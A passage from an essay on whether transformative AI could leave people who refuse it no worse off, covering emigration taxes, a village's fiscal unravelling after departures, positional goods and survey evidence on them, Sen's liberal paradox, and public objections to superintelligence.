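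Bhagwati (1979), in *International Migration of the Highly Skilled*, gave several reasons for taxing skilled emigrants. Emigrants gain a great deal, while the people they leave behind may lose. Part of an emigrant's gain is a windfall, because rich countries admit so few people. The reason he found most compelling was "representation without taxation": many emigrants remain citizens of their old country, and may even vote there, without paying tax to it.

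In *A Case against Taxes and Quotas on High-Skill Emigration*, Clemens (2014) argues against such taxes using the example of a nurse who wants to leave Malawi for Britain. He supposes that her departure would cost other Malawians $65,000 over her career. Staying would cost her $338,000, and training a replacement would cost the government $30,000. Both sides would do best if she left and paid slightly more than the $30,000 training cost. If they can't bargain, Clemens thinks the most efficient rule is to let her go freely and have the government train someone else.

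That would be efficient but not a Pareto improvement, since Malawi's taxpayers would be $30,000 poorer. Bhagwati's later tax would nearly cover their loss. At 10% of her $40,000 British salary for ten years, it would be worth about $27,000 at the start of her career, discounting later payments as Clemens does. The original 15% tax would be worth $64,500, more than twice the cost of a replacement.

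Collecting the money is harder. Schiff (2026) notes in *Brain Drain, Education Subsidy and the Bhagwati Tax* that the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, but most countries don't, and a poor country can't easily find out what its emigrants earn. It would need help from the country they moved to. A village of stayers would likewise depend on the joiners' city to collect the tax, and the city could stop collecting it at any time.

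### Why the chance to leave makes more people train

Some economists think emigration can leave a country with more skilled people than before. Suppose a nursing degree costs a student $30,000 and adds $20,000 to her lifetime earnings at home or $300,000 abroad. The degree isn't worth it if nobody can emigrate, but if one nurse in ten can, it adds $48,000 to earnings on average, so students enrol, and nine out of ten then stay. If a fraction *p* of trained people leave, the country ends up with more of them when the number who train grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *p*). An increase of 12% is enough if a tenth leave, but the number has to more than double if half leave.

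The best evidence comes from the Philippines. In 2000 the United States made far more visas available to foreign nurses, and in 2007 the extra visas suddenly ran out. The number of Filipino nurses moving to the United States each year rose from under 2,000 to about 7,000, then fell back. Enrolment in nursing degrees in the Philippines rose from 90,000 in 2000 to more than 400,000 in 2006, although Filipino officials had feared a disaster and a former health secretary spoke of a "brain hemorrhage".

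*Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (Abarcar and Theoharides, 2021) compares provinces that had traditionally sent many nurses abroad with provinces that had sent few. Nursing enrolment in the first group rose faster when the visas became available and dropped when they ran out. Both changes are hard to explain by anything other than the visas. For each additional nurse who left, about nine more people qualified as nurses in the Philippines.

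Most of the new nursing students switched from other subjects, so other professions may have lost people, although more students graduated overall. The extra graduates were also less likely to pass the licensing exam. Bhagwati warned in 1979 that if 100 nurses a year could leave and 1,000 trained in the hope of doing so, 900 might end up unemployed. Abarcar and Theoharides found that many who stayed did get nursing jobs, but those who failed the exam couldn't.

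*Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, concludes that opportunities to emigrate often increase the number of skilled people at home. The table lists some of the studies it discusses.

| Place | How researchers identified the effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| India | Changes in American visa limits for skilled workers | A 10% rise in Indians' American earnings raised IT employment in India by 5.8% |
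| Eastern Europe | Differences in when workers gained access to Western European jobs | Labour costs rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, but the effects faded |
| Italy | Differences between regions in how many young, skilled people left after a recession | A large rise in departures (one standard deviation) cut the number of new firms by 4.8% |
| 53 African countries | A statistical method meant to separate cause from coincidence | Departures didn't substantially reduce the number of doctors and nurses, or measurably worsen health |

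Emigrants also send money home, invest there and sometimes return with new skills. Batista and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from large middle-income countries and describes average effects, which can hide losers. For example, an earlier study by Michel Beine and others, cited by Schiff, found that most developing countries lost skilled people through emigration, even though developing countries as a whole gained them because some large countries did.

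A trial in Nigeria is more relevant to people who stay in a village than any of these. The government randomly assigned new doctors to rural communities, and infant deaths there fell enough to close the gap with the cities. Batista and colleagues infer that these communities lacked doctors because doctors prefer to live elsewhere in the country, not because they emigrate. But the trial suggests that children may die when a village loses its doctor, and the village is no better off if she moves elsewhere in the country rather than abroad.

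There are also two reasons to doubt that AI would produce the same gain. The Philippines kept most of its new nurses because few of them could get visas. But a usable right to leave requires some community to admit everyone who wants to come, so a country may keep none of the people it trains. People who plan to leave would also need a reason to learn the skills that stayers need, and hardly anyone would study nursing to move to a city where machines do the nursing.

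### Whether a state may keep its doctors

If a poor country can't replace people who leave, it might try to stop them from leaving. In *Justice, Fairness, and the Brain Drain* (2016), the philosophers Blake and Brock summarise their debate over whether it may do so. They agree that the situation is troubling. When they wrote, Malawi had one doctor for every 50,000 people, while Japan had about 100.

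Gillian Brock argues that a state may ask graduates to repay the cost of their training or work in the country for a time before emigrating, and in some circumstances may temporarily prevent them from leaving. She reasons that their fellow citizens paid for the training and reasonably expected to benefit, and that educated people are the most able to build good institutions. She limits this to poor states with legitimate governments that use their resources responsibly, and to no more than a few years of service.

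Michael Blake replies that a state has authority over the people within its borders but no right to insist that they stay. He thinks it is unfair to make a young nurse bear the burden of global poverty when she did little to cause it. He also expects fewer people to train if training means they can't leave. He accepts that some inequalities may continue because every way of ending them would be wrong.

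Both accept that a state may sometimes hold people to a contract they freely signed. In *Expanding the Brain Drain Debate*, Carens argues that the two don't disagree about any important principle, and that the debate should also cover what rich states and skilled individuals owe to the places that lose people.

Brock's stronger measures don't work in the argument about AI. Without transformative AI, a doctor could have moved to an ordinary city whenever she liked, so keeping her in the village would make her worse off to protect her patients. A contract signed before her training is different, because she could have refused it, but it would only delay the village's loss by a few years. Carens's suggestion that rich states have duties fits this case best, since the joiners' city gains the doctor and has the money to replace her.

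### A village that loses its doctor

Suppose a village has 1,000 people, 400 of whom each pay $3,000 a year in local taxes. The village spends $500 a year on each resident, plus $700,000 a year on fixed costs such as the water system, the school building and the doctor's $150,000 salary. An AI-rich city then opens nearby. The village's only doctor and 79 other taxpayers move there with their families, a total of 200 people, and the village would have to pay a new doctor $250,000 a year.

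| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 800 |
| Taxpayers | 400 | 320 |
| Revenue at $3,000 each | $1,200,000 | $960,000 |
| Spending of $500 per resident | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Costs that stay the same, including the doctor | $700,000 | $800,000 |
| Shortfall | none | $240,000 |

The village needs another $240,000 a year, or $750 from each remaining taxpayer, to keep its services. A 1.5% tax on the incomes of the 80 taxpayers who left would cover this if each earns $200,000 in the city. Bhagwati's 10% tax would raise more than six times that amount. The city would owe less if some of the 80 would have left even without AI. Clemens finds that skilled workers already leave small districts about as often as they leave small countries.

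The payment makes up for the money lost by people who stay, but it doesn't replace the company of those who left. A widow whose sister has moved to the city can't use the money to replace her, and a single man of 25 may find that most of the women his age have gone. The city could pay for visits, which would help the widow more than the single man.

The city might offer the village a free AI doctor instead of money. The village would then save the human doctor's whole salary, so its costs would fall to $950,000, which the 320 remaining taxpayers could cover without any payment from the city. If the AI diagnosed illness better than the human doctor did, the villagers might also live longer.

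Whether this makes up for the loss depends on what they valued. Someone who mainly wanted good treatment is better off than before, while someone who liked being treated by a woman who had known him since childhood has lost something that a new human doctor couldn't immediately replace either. Maya wanted to live without AI, and the village now offers her AI or no doctor. Her health may improve, so she may well be better off on the welfare version of the test. She is worse off on the preference version, which proposals for opting in rely on, than in a future where the village still had its human doctor. A nurse who consulted an AI system in the city might satisfy some of Maya's neighbours but probably wouldn't satisfy her.

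Maya needs both the $240,000 and a human doctor who is willing to come, and the doctor may become harder to find than the money. If AI treats nearly everyone, few people will study medicine, and medical schools may close. Stayers might have to run their own medical school, which a single village couldn't afford.

### How departures can empty a village

Suppose the city sends nothing, and the village hires the new doctor and raises taxes to pay for everything. Suppose also that 60 of the 320 remaining taxpayers will move to the city if their tax goes above $3,500, another 60 if it goes above $4,200, another 60 above $5,000 and another 60 above $6,500. The other 80 will stay however high the tax goes.

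| Taxpayers left | Tax each must pay | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | $3,000 | 80 leave because they want to live with AI |
| 320 | $3,750 | 60 leave because the tax is above $3,500 |
| 260 | $4,327 | 60 leave because the tax is above $4,200 |
| 200 | $5,250 | 60 leave because the tax is above $5,000 |
| 140 | $6,964 | 60 leave because the tax is above $6,500 |
| 80 | $11,250 | Nobody else wants to leave |

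As each group leaves, fewer people share the same fixed costs, so the tax rises enough to drive out the next group. If the last 80 people can't afford $11,250 each, they must close the school or the clinic, and families with children or illnesses may then have to leave.

By the end, 320 of the 400 taxpayers have moved to the city, but only 80 of them, 20% of the village, preferred life with AI. The other 240 would have stayed if their taxes had remained at $3,000, so they are worse off than before even though nobody forced them to move. An observer who saw only how many people left might wrongly conclude that 80% of the village preferred life with AI.

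Early payments are much cheaper than late ones. A payment of $80,000 a year after the first departures would have kept the tax at $3,500 and prevented all later departures, though each remaining taxpayer would still have been $500 worse off. The full $240,000 would have prevented that loss too. Once only 80 taxpayers are left, restoring their tax to $3,000 takes $660,000 a year and does not bring their neighbours back.

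Something like this happened on St Kilda, a group of remote Scottish islands. About 110 people lived there in 1851, and 36 of them left for Australia the following year. Others left over the next decades, until too few able-bodied adults remained to do the work. In 1930 the last 36 islanders asked the government to move them to the mainland.

Such a decline isn't inevitable. When people leave, houses become cheaper, which may persuade others to stay or attract newcomers. A community that has many children and keeps most of them, as the Amish do, can grow despite steady departures. Stayers from different places could also move to one place. Five villages that had each shrunk to 80 taxpayers could form one village of 400, with a tax of $3,250, but four-fifths of the stayers would have to leave their homes to keep their way of life.

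## Goods that depend on what others have

Suppose the village keeps its people, its low taxes and its human doctor, and Maya earns as much as she would have without transformative AI. She could still be worse off, because some things people want depend on how they compare with others. If the joiners become a hundred times richer, she becomes much poorer relative to them.

Economists call goods that depend on what others have "positional goods". Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he argued that growth could give everyone a washing machine but not a secluded house by a lake or a job at the top of an organisation. One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but nobody sees better if everyone does it. Robert Frank developed the idea in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), concentrating on how people compare what they have with what others have.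 A lake house is positional in Hirsch's sense because there isn't enough lakeside for everybody, but it is positional in Frank's sense only if its owner would enjoy it less when other people had better ones.

| What people want | Example | What abundance can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rank itself | Being the best singer in the village | Nothing, because somebody has to come second |
| Goods that signal rank | An expensive watch | Make the watch cheap, after which it signals nothing |
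| Physically unique things | A holy site or a view | Make visits easier, but not create a second one |
| Power over others | Being someone's boss or landlord | Make people harder to control |

If people cared only about rank, no change could be a Pareto improvement. If Ana, Ben and Carla rank first, second and third in wealth, Carla can't move up unless someone else moves down, and making all three a thousand times richer wouldn't change their ranks.

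Signals are a little different because people can switch from one to another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that once machines do most production, proof that a human was involved will become a luxury, as it already is in live theatre and handmade goods. That might help the village carpenter who couldn't match an AI-run factory's prices. Buyers might pay him his old price of $1,000 a table, or more, if they could check that he had made it. It would help a clerk less, because few people would gain status from having an invoice processed by hand.

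Power is the hardest case. A landlord whose tenants all come to own houses loses his power over them, and if he enjoyed that power, he counts as a loser under the strict test. Drexler thinks growth can ease rivalry over status "to some degree", since the rich could stay just as far ahead while everyone lived well, but he doesn't claim the same about power.

### How much a stayer could lose

Suppose a person's welfare is

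ln(own consumption) − γ ln(average consumption),

where γ measures how much other people's consumption matters. If γ is 0, people care only about what they have themselves. If γ is 1, they care only about how it compares with the average.

If Maya's consumption stays the same while the average grows *g*-fold, she loses γ ln *g*. To offset that loss, her consumption would have to be multiplied by *g*^γ, which is ten if γ is 0.5 and the average grows hundredfold. At 65 she would then need $800,000 a year to be as well off as she would have been on $80,000 in a future without transformative AI.

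If everyone's consumption grows *g*-fold, each person's welfare changes by (1 − γ) ln *g*, so equal growth still helps everyone as long as γ is below 1. If γ is exactly 1, equal growth helps nobody, and Maya would need the full hundredfold increase to be as well off as before.

Maya wants to live as she did before, but she can't do that while spending ten times as much. If she banks the payment and carries on as usual, her consumption doesn't change, so in this formula she recovers none of what she lost.

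### How much people care

The best-known evidence is Sara Solnick and David Hemenway's survey *Is More Always Better?* (1998), which asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 and others $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the smaller income. Under the formula above, the smaller income is better for anyone whose γ is more than a third.

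The respondents cared less about how their holidays compared with other people's. Hemenway's explanation, in an interview with Harvard Magazine, was that people compare what they can see, so cars matter but "clothespins don't matter".

Harvard staff aren't typical, but Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 adults in Germany similar questions. Respondents chose between earning €3,000 a month where others get €2,000 and earning €4,000 where others get €6,000. Only 32.8% took the smaller income, which is the better choice for anyone with a γ above about 0.26. The share choosing relative advantage was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose relative advantage for everything except debt, so the questions seem to measure concern about standing. The income figure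 may understate that concern, because people who are short of money have a good reason to take the larger sum whatever others get.

A child's intelligence was the only item for which more Germans wanted a relative advantage than an absolute one. This is a problem for stayers with children, because if joiners can raise their children's intelligence with implants, Maya's daughter Elsa could fall from the middle of her generation to near the bottom without becoming any less intelligent.

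Hypothetical choices may not show how people feel about their actual neighbours. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer matched the reported happiness of about 10,000 Americans with average earnings in their areas, which each had at least 100,000 people. People reported being less happy when their neighbours earned more, by about as much as if their own income had fallen by the same amount. That would put γ near 1. Luttmer controlled for house prices. He also followed the same people over time, which makes it less likely that the result came from unhappy people moving to rich areas.

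Later work makes the picture less clear. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham, 2016) used a large Gallup survey and found that Americans were happier when people in their own postal district, with about 7,500 residents, were richer, but less happy when people in the wider metropolitan area were. Rich neighbours pay for good schools and safe parks, but a rich region is expensive to live in. Once the analysis accounted for these things, the harm from other people's income disappeared or became a benefit.

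They also describe a study by Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone in which the results depended on how happiness was measured. When people rated their lives as a whole, the benefit of higher income was at most about 20% smaller for whole areas than for individuals. When people said how happy they had felt the day before, richer states were no happier than poorer ones, although richer individuals were happier than poorer ones.

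The table translates these findings into values of γ. The translation is rough because the studies measure income rather than consumption.

| Evidence | Implied γ | Consumption Maya would need after hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| German survey, a third of respondents | above 0.26 | more than 3.3 times as much |
| Harvard survey, about half of respondents | above 0.33 | more than 4.6 times as much |
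| Luttmer | about 1 | about 100 times as much |
| Deaton and Stone, life as a whole | at most 0.2 | up to 2.5 times as much |
| Deaton and Stone, the day before | about 1 | about 100 times as much |
| Ifcher and colleagues, after accounting for prices and services | 0 or less | no more than before |

None of these studies looked at anything like a hundredfold gap. The formula assumes that people are worse off the further ahead others get, however large the gap, and there is evidence against that. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown's *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* compared explanations for the link between income and well-being, using Gallup data on more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In the great majority of countries, well-being depended on how many people earned more than you, not on how much more they earned. With absolute income held constant,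 people at the top of their country's income ranking rated their lives 0.97 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale than people at the bottom.

If that holds for stayers, their loss has a limit, and it would be the same whether the joiners were ten times richer or ten thousand times richer. Someone who fell from the middle of the ranking to the bottom would lose about half a point, slightly less than the gap between the unemployed and people with full-time jobs. That is a serious loss, but money or better health could plausibly make up for it.

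However, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues left out the richest and poorest 5%, so they didn't test extreme gaps. They also can't show that low rank causes unhappiness, since people may earn less because they are unhappy. Rank stopped predicting well-being when they adjusted incomes for household size. Their finding that absolute income hardly matters depends on controlling for things like national health spending, which is part of what income buys.

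Another test, *On relative income and life satisfaction*, covers 101 countries and reaches a different conclusion about absolute income. If Hirsch is right, relative income should matter more as countries grow richer. But life satisfaction depended less on relative income and more on absolute income in rich countries than in poor ones. If that trend continued, people in a world made rich by AI would care less about their relative standing than people do now.

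*No meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health* (Sommet, Fillon, Rudmann and colleagues, 2025) combined 168 studies of 11.4 million people and found that those in more unequal places did not report lower well-being. We should expect this result even if people care about their income rank, because widening the gaps between incomes leaves everyone's rank unchanged. The result therefore doesn't show that people don't mind others being far richer.

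### Places that can't be copied

AI could make lakeside houses cheap to build without adding any lakeside land. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models what happens to the price of something fixed in supply, such as land, when AI makes other goods cheap. Suppose people care equally about land and other non-automated goods, so they spend the same amount on each. An economy has resources worth $1,000 and uses $400 of them to make automated goods. That leaves $600 for other non-automated goods, so people also spend $600 on land. If AI cuts the cost of the automated goods to $100, spending on land rises to $900, and the same land costs 50% more. But if people buy so much more at the lower prices that the automated goods use $500 of resources, spending on land falls to $500. So cheaper automated goods make land more expensive only if people end up spending less on those goods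 in total.

Who gets the land depends partly on who already owns it. With the same equal preferences, each person's final share of the land is halfway between their share of total purchasing power and their initial share of the land. A tenant with 1% of the purchasing power and no land can rent 0.5% of the lakeside. If the joiners' growth cuts his share of purchasing power to 0.01%, he can rent only 0.005%. An owner who started with 1% of the lakeside can still afford about 0.5%, and makes a good profit on the rest. Rising land prices would therefore hurt stayers who rent, and children who haven't bought land yet, much more than stayers who own their homes.

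Instead of selling access to public places to the highest bidder, the authorities could give everyone the same number of points, which people could spend on visits but not sell. Access would be equal, but someone who cared about a place three times as much as her neighbour would get no more time there than he did. In Song's model, giving her three-quarters of their combined time there would maximise their total satisfaction. If nobody can measure how much people care, equal points may still be the fairest choice.

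Lotteries and turns work better when people live longer. About 2 million people a year make the pilgrimage to Mecca, and there are about 2 billion Muslims, so giving each of them one turn would take around 1,000 years. Someone with 50 adult years has about a 5% chance of getting a turn. A joiner who lived for 1,400 years could expect to go. Stayers might do worse than they do now, because the queue would grow once joiners stopped dying. The organisers could fix this by letting people with ordinary lifespans go first, which would do little harm to anyone who lives long enough to wait a few centuries.

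*Stratified Utopia* points out that a simulated Jerusalem or an equivalent site elsewhere would not satisfy people who care about the real one. Sharing a holy site can also leave both sides feeling they have lost. In Hebron, Jews and Muslims revere the same building as the tomb of Abraham. Israel divided it between them in 1994, after a Jewish gunman killed 29 Muslims at prayer there, and gave each group sole use of the whole building for ten days a year. Many Muslims regard the division as the loss of part of a mosque. Two groups can take turns if both want to use a building, but that doesn't help if one of them wants it gone.

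### Agreeing to stop competing

Contests over status use up resources without changing the total amount of status. If two families each spend $10,000 more on a wedding to outdo the other, neither gets ahead and both are $10,000 poorer. *Stratified Utopia* infers that people would have good reason to limit such contests, and that only war or uncoordinated markets would let them run unchecked. The essay also predicts that people will compete for status over expensive things close to home rather than distant galaxies, just as people today don't show off their wealth by the total weight of what they own.

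The argument works for the two families because they are evenly matched. A family that expects to win has less reason to agree, and joiners competing with stayers would nearly always expect to win. Evenly matched people may also find an agreement hard to enforce. European rulers tried for centuries to restrict who could wear silk and fur, and their subjects largely ignored the rules. Frank has long favoured a steeply rising tax on spending, which needs no agreement between the competitors. Such a tax could reduce waste and help pay for compensation, but it wouldn't move Maya up the ranking, because the same families would still have the grandest weddings if everyone spent less on them.

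### More than one ladder

Competition for rank is zero-sum only when everyone cares about the same ranking. Suppose that among three people, Ana is the best cook, Ben the best chess player and Carla the best singer. Only one of them can come first if they all judge themselves by income, but all three come first by their own standards if each cares most about what they do best.

In a chapter on envy in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick says he thinks a society can best avoid large differences in self-esteem by having no common view of which abilities matter most. His framework of many communities would help, since each could honour different things. A village of stayers might admire patience or a good harvest and ignore how many houses a joiner owned.

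Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that the link between income rank and well-being was 80% weaker in the countries where people volunteer and help one another the most than in the countries where they do so the least. The link was about three times as strong in the most materialistic countries as in the least. We can't be sure that volunteering weakens the link, but we would expect this pattern if income is only one of several ways to earn respect.

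AI will be better than people on most of these status ladders, but that may matter less than it seems. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still care who the best human player is. Enhanced people who join are a bigger threat, because a contest limited to humans would not exclude them. Villages could hold separate contests for enhanced and unenhanced people, as boxing does for different weights, if everyone agreed who was eligible for each.

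Nozick also saw that local esteem can be fragile. He imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while his neighbours can each sink only one. Everyone thinks he is very good until the professional player Jerry West arrives. After that, the man can no longer think of himself in the same way, even though his skill hasn't changed.

### Whether living apart means living in ignorance

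Living among other stayers might spare stayers some envy if people compare themselves mainly with those around them, but the evidence doesn't settle how far from richer people they should live. Luttmer found that having rich neighbours hurt people most if they socialised with them. In the American results, however, people were happier when those close by were wealthy and less happy when the wider region was. A village near a rich city could get the city's high prices without its parks and schools. The pattern was reversed for poor people in poor districts, who were hurt by richer neighbours and helped by a richer region. Stayers might resemble that group more.

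Learning what others have can affect people's happiness even when nobody's income changes. In 2001, online tax records made it easy for Norwegians to look up each other's incomes. The economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia estimated in 2020 that this widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. If stayers knew less about what joiners have, they would probably mind it less. But people who are kept ignorant, as they would be by the firewalls in *Stratified Utopia*, can't make real use of a right to leave.

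People can know about others' wealth without measuring themselves by it. The Amish see richer neighbours every day. In *Beyond Money* (2004), Ed Diener and Martin Seligman collected ratings of life satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 7. Amish people in Pennsylvania averaged 5.8, the same as a group of the richest Americans. An Amish group in Illinois averaged 4.9, still above neutral. The samples were small, and people who hated Amish life had mostly left, but many people can clearly live happily beside wealth they have chosen not to pursue.

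There are also options between full exposure and secrecy. Perez-Truglia told the American Economic Association that transparency isn't simply "either on or off". From 2014, for example, Norwegians could find out who had looked up their tax records, which gave people a reason not to snoop on their friends. A village could likewise make sure that everyone knew how joiners lived in the city and how to become one, without showing stayers the city's luxuries every day.

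Some of those facts would be painful in themselves. Elsa has to learn that people in the city can live for 1,400 years, and she may then feel worse about dying at 85 than her grandfather Luis would have felt in a world where everyone died at that age. But if the city will take her, she has a choice he would not have had. The loss is harder to dismiss if the treatment only works in childhood and her parents have already turned it down.

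## People who object to others leaving

Ruth lives in Maya's village. Suppose the joiners' city pays the village so well that Ruth keeps her income, her neighbours and her doctor, and she never compares herself with anyone. She still believes people ought to die when their time comes, and she would rather nobody lived for 1,400 years. If that preference counts, other people make her worse off by joining.

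If every preference counts, one person like Ruth defeats the claim, provided she prefers a world in which nobody joins to every world in which somebody does. Paying her wouldn't help, because she would still prefer that nobody joined. If only one person in a billion felt this way, we would expect eight such people among eight billion, and the chance of there being none would be about 1 in 3,000. The same test would have blocked votes for women and marriages between Catholics and Protestants, since many people objected to both.

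Premise 4 avoids the problem by counting only complaints about one's own life. One of the best-known reasons for such a rule comes from an argument about two people and a novel.

### Two readers and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the idea that some choices should be up to one person. If you want pink walls at home, you should be free to have them even if most people would prefer them white. His formal condition requires only that at least two people each get to settle one matter for themselves. He proved that even this can conflict with the Pareto principle, which here means that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank the first higher.

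In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading the book. According to a passage quoted in *Lewd and Prude* (2009), on the blog Crooked Timber, he would enjoy corrupting Prude with it even more.

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
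|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) describes a planner who tries to turn these into a single ranking. If Prude isn't going to read the book, whether Lewd reads it is up to Lewd. He wants to, so the planner ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". If Lewd isn't going to read it, whether Prude does is up to Prude. He doesn't want to, so the planner ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". Together, these rankings put "Lewd reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it", so the Pareto principle requires the opposite order. Whichever outcome the planner chooses, another one ranks above it.

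Some economists reply that the two could sign a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Both would prefer this to Lewd reading it. But someone would have to check that Prude was reading the book and that Lewd had no second copy, which would destroy much of the privacy that the liberty was supposed to protect.

The conflict disappears if we count only what each man wants for himself. Prude doesn't want to read the book and Lewd does, so both get what they want if Lewd reads it, which is also what happens if nobody interferes. Counting their preferences about each other favours a change that respect for liberty rules out. Ruth's case is different because counting such preferences blocks changes that respect for liberty permits.

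The paradox shows that nobody can promise both to count all preferences in full and to let people always run their own lives. It doesn't prove that liberty should take priority. A person could still count every preference and conclude that society may sometimes decide what people read.

### Why people object

Ruth's reason is only one of several, and premise 4 does not exclude them all.

| Why someone objects | Example | What the complaint is about |
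|---|---|---|
| Fear | The joiners' AI might kill everyone | The objector's own life |
| Loss | A son or part of a congregation leaves | The objector's own life, at least partly |
| Belief that joining is wrong | Nobody should live for centuries or settle other planets | How other people live |
| Concern for a victim | Joiners might mistreat children, animals or digital minds | Somebody else's life |
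| Desire to harm or rule | A preacher wants people to obey him, or sinners to suffer | How other people live |

Fear is usually easy to classify, and premise 1 covers it, but fear based on religious doctrine is harder. A man who expects God to punish the whole world for the joiners' pride is afraid for his own life. Counting his fear would give a veto to anyone who believes in collective punishment, but dismissing it would mean that an authority had in effect decided his religion is false. The best approach seems to be to judge risks by evidence that people of different faiths can check, though he may reasonably feel that this takes sides.

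Losses can be serious even when nobody has a right to prevent them. Orthodox Jews need ten men for some prayers. If a village has exactly ten and one of them joins, the other nine can no longer hold a full service. Their own religious life has got worse, so premise 4 doesn't exclude their complaint. If they would mind as much had he moved to an ordinary city, they are complaining about losing the tenth man. If they mind only because he now expects to live for centuries, they object to how he lives. Many parents whose children joined would probably both miss them and object to how they live.

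Someone who fears that joiners will create digital minds and make them suffer has an objection worth taking seriously, even though it isn't about her own life. If the minds do suffer, they are the ones who are worse off, even if nobody else knows. The force of her objection depends on whether she is right, not on how upset she is or how many people agree with her. The same goes for objections on behalf of animals, or of children whose parents join for them. A person who wants Mars to stay lifeless has a harder case to make, because it is unclear who the victim would be.

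The preacher may also lose income and friends when his followers leave. Those losses count as his own, unlike his unfulfilled wish that they obey him. In practice, even if he mainly wanted their obedience, he would probably say, perhaps sincerely, that he misses them.

### Which objections are common

Recent American polls found a lot of opposition to superintelligence, much of it apparently about safety. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of those surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial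 Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Most of these people don't want to ban AI permanently. When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% think so, a view someone could hold while still wanting AI eventually.

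Poll results depend heavily on the options people are given. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of voters supported a bill in Congress that would ban superintelligence and pause AI development until guardrails were in place. But in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters who had to choose between mandatory safety standards and an outright ban on more powerful systems preferred the standards by 66% to 21%. Many people may support a ban mainly because they want some kind of action on AI.

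An older survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), is more useful for objections like Ruth's. It asked 2,000 adults about "superhuman" AI, defined as significantly exceeding the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. Thirty percent thought nobody should ever develop it. The survey also asked whether various possible benefits were good or bad reasons to develop it.

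| Possible benefit | Good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | 22% |
| Exploring and colonising space | 56% | 19% |
| Expanding human capabilities and consciousness | 53% | 23% |

Only 8% called curing diseases a bad reason to develop AI that matches human experts. The gap between 8% and 22% suggests that some people object to ending ageing and death in particular. The comparison is rough because the two questions were about different kinds of AI, and because people may call something a bad reason when they don't believe it will happen.

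In a Bryson Gillette survey, 66% of respondents said possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 61% said the same about the transformation of human society and values. Among those who knew most about what AI could already do, the figures were 79% and 66%. Some of the unease about how society would change is about people's own lives.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct question about principle. It asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 whether it is wrong to create AI "regardless of the potential benefits". Of these, 26.5% agreed at least somewhat, 49.5% disagreed, and the rest did neither. Only 7.1% agreed strongly, but that would be about 19 million American adults. The survey had described AI as including self-driving cars and music recommendations, so respondents were not necessarily thinking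 about immortality or superintelligence.

Concern for digital minds is also common, but mild. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) measured agreement on a scale from −2 to 2. The public averaged 0.20 on the statement that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, and −0.13 on a government ban. AI researchers were more opposed to a ban, at −0.91. The public agreed much more strongly, at 1.43, that developers should put safeguards in place now.

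None of these surveys asked whether people would still object to others joining if they were certain it could not affect them, so we can't tell how many people share Ruth's view and how many are simply afraid. Polls are even less likely to reveal how many people want others to suffer, since few would admit it.

Some campaigners would give weight to every kind of objection. A 2025 statement described in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* demands a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". Scientific agreement would address people's fears, but the public can withhold its support for any reason, so the buy-in condition would count Ruth's view as much as anyone's.

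### Leaving out preferences about other people

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that counting external preferences means treating some people as less than equals. Suppose a hospital has one bed for two patients and decides who gets it by adding up the whole town's preferences. If many townspeople despise one patient's race and want him to go without, he may lose the bed because of what they think of him. Friendly preferences are also a problem, because a popular patient has her admirers' preferences counted in her favor as well as her own. Similarly, if external preferences counted, whether Maya's husband Daniel could join would depend on how many strangers disapproved of him.

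The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar view from within utilitarianism. He thought utilitarians should count people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't require us to help him hurt another. He therefore excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He later excluded all external preferences, which would rule out Ruth's. His earlier rule would have counted her preference, because she isn't malicious and may sincerely grieve for the joiners.

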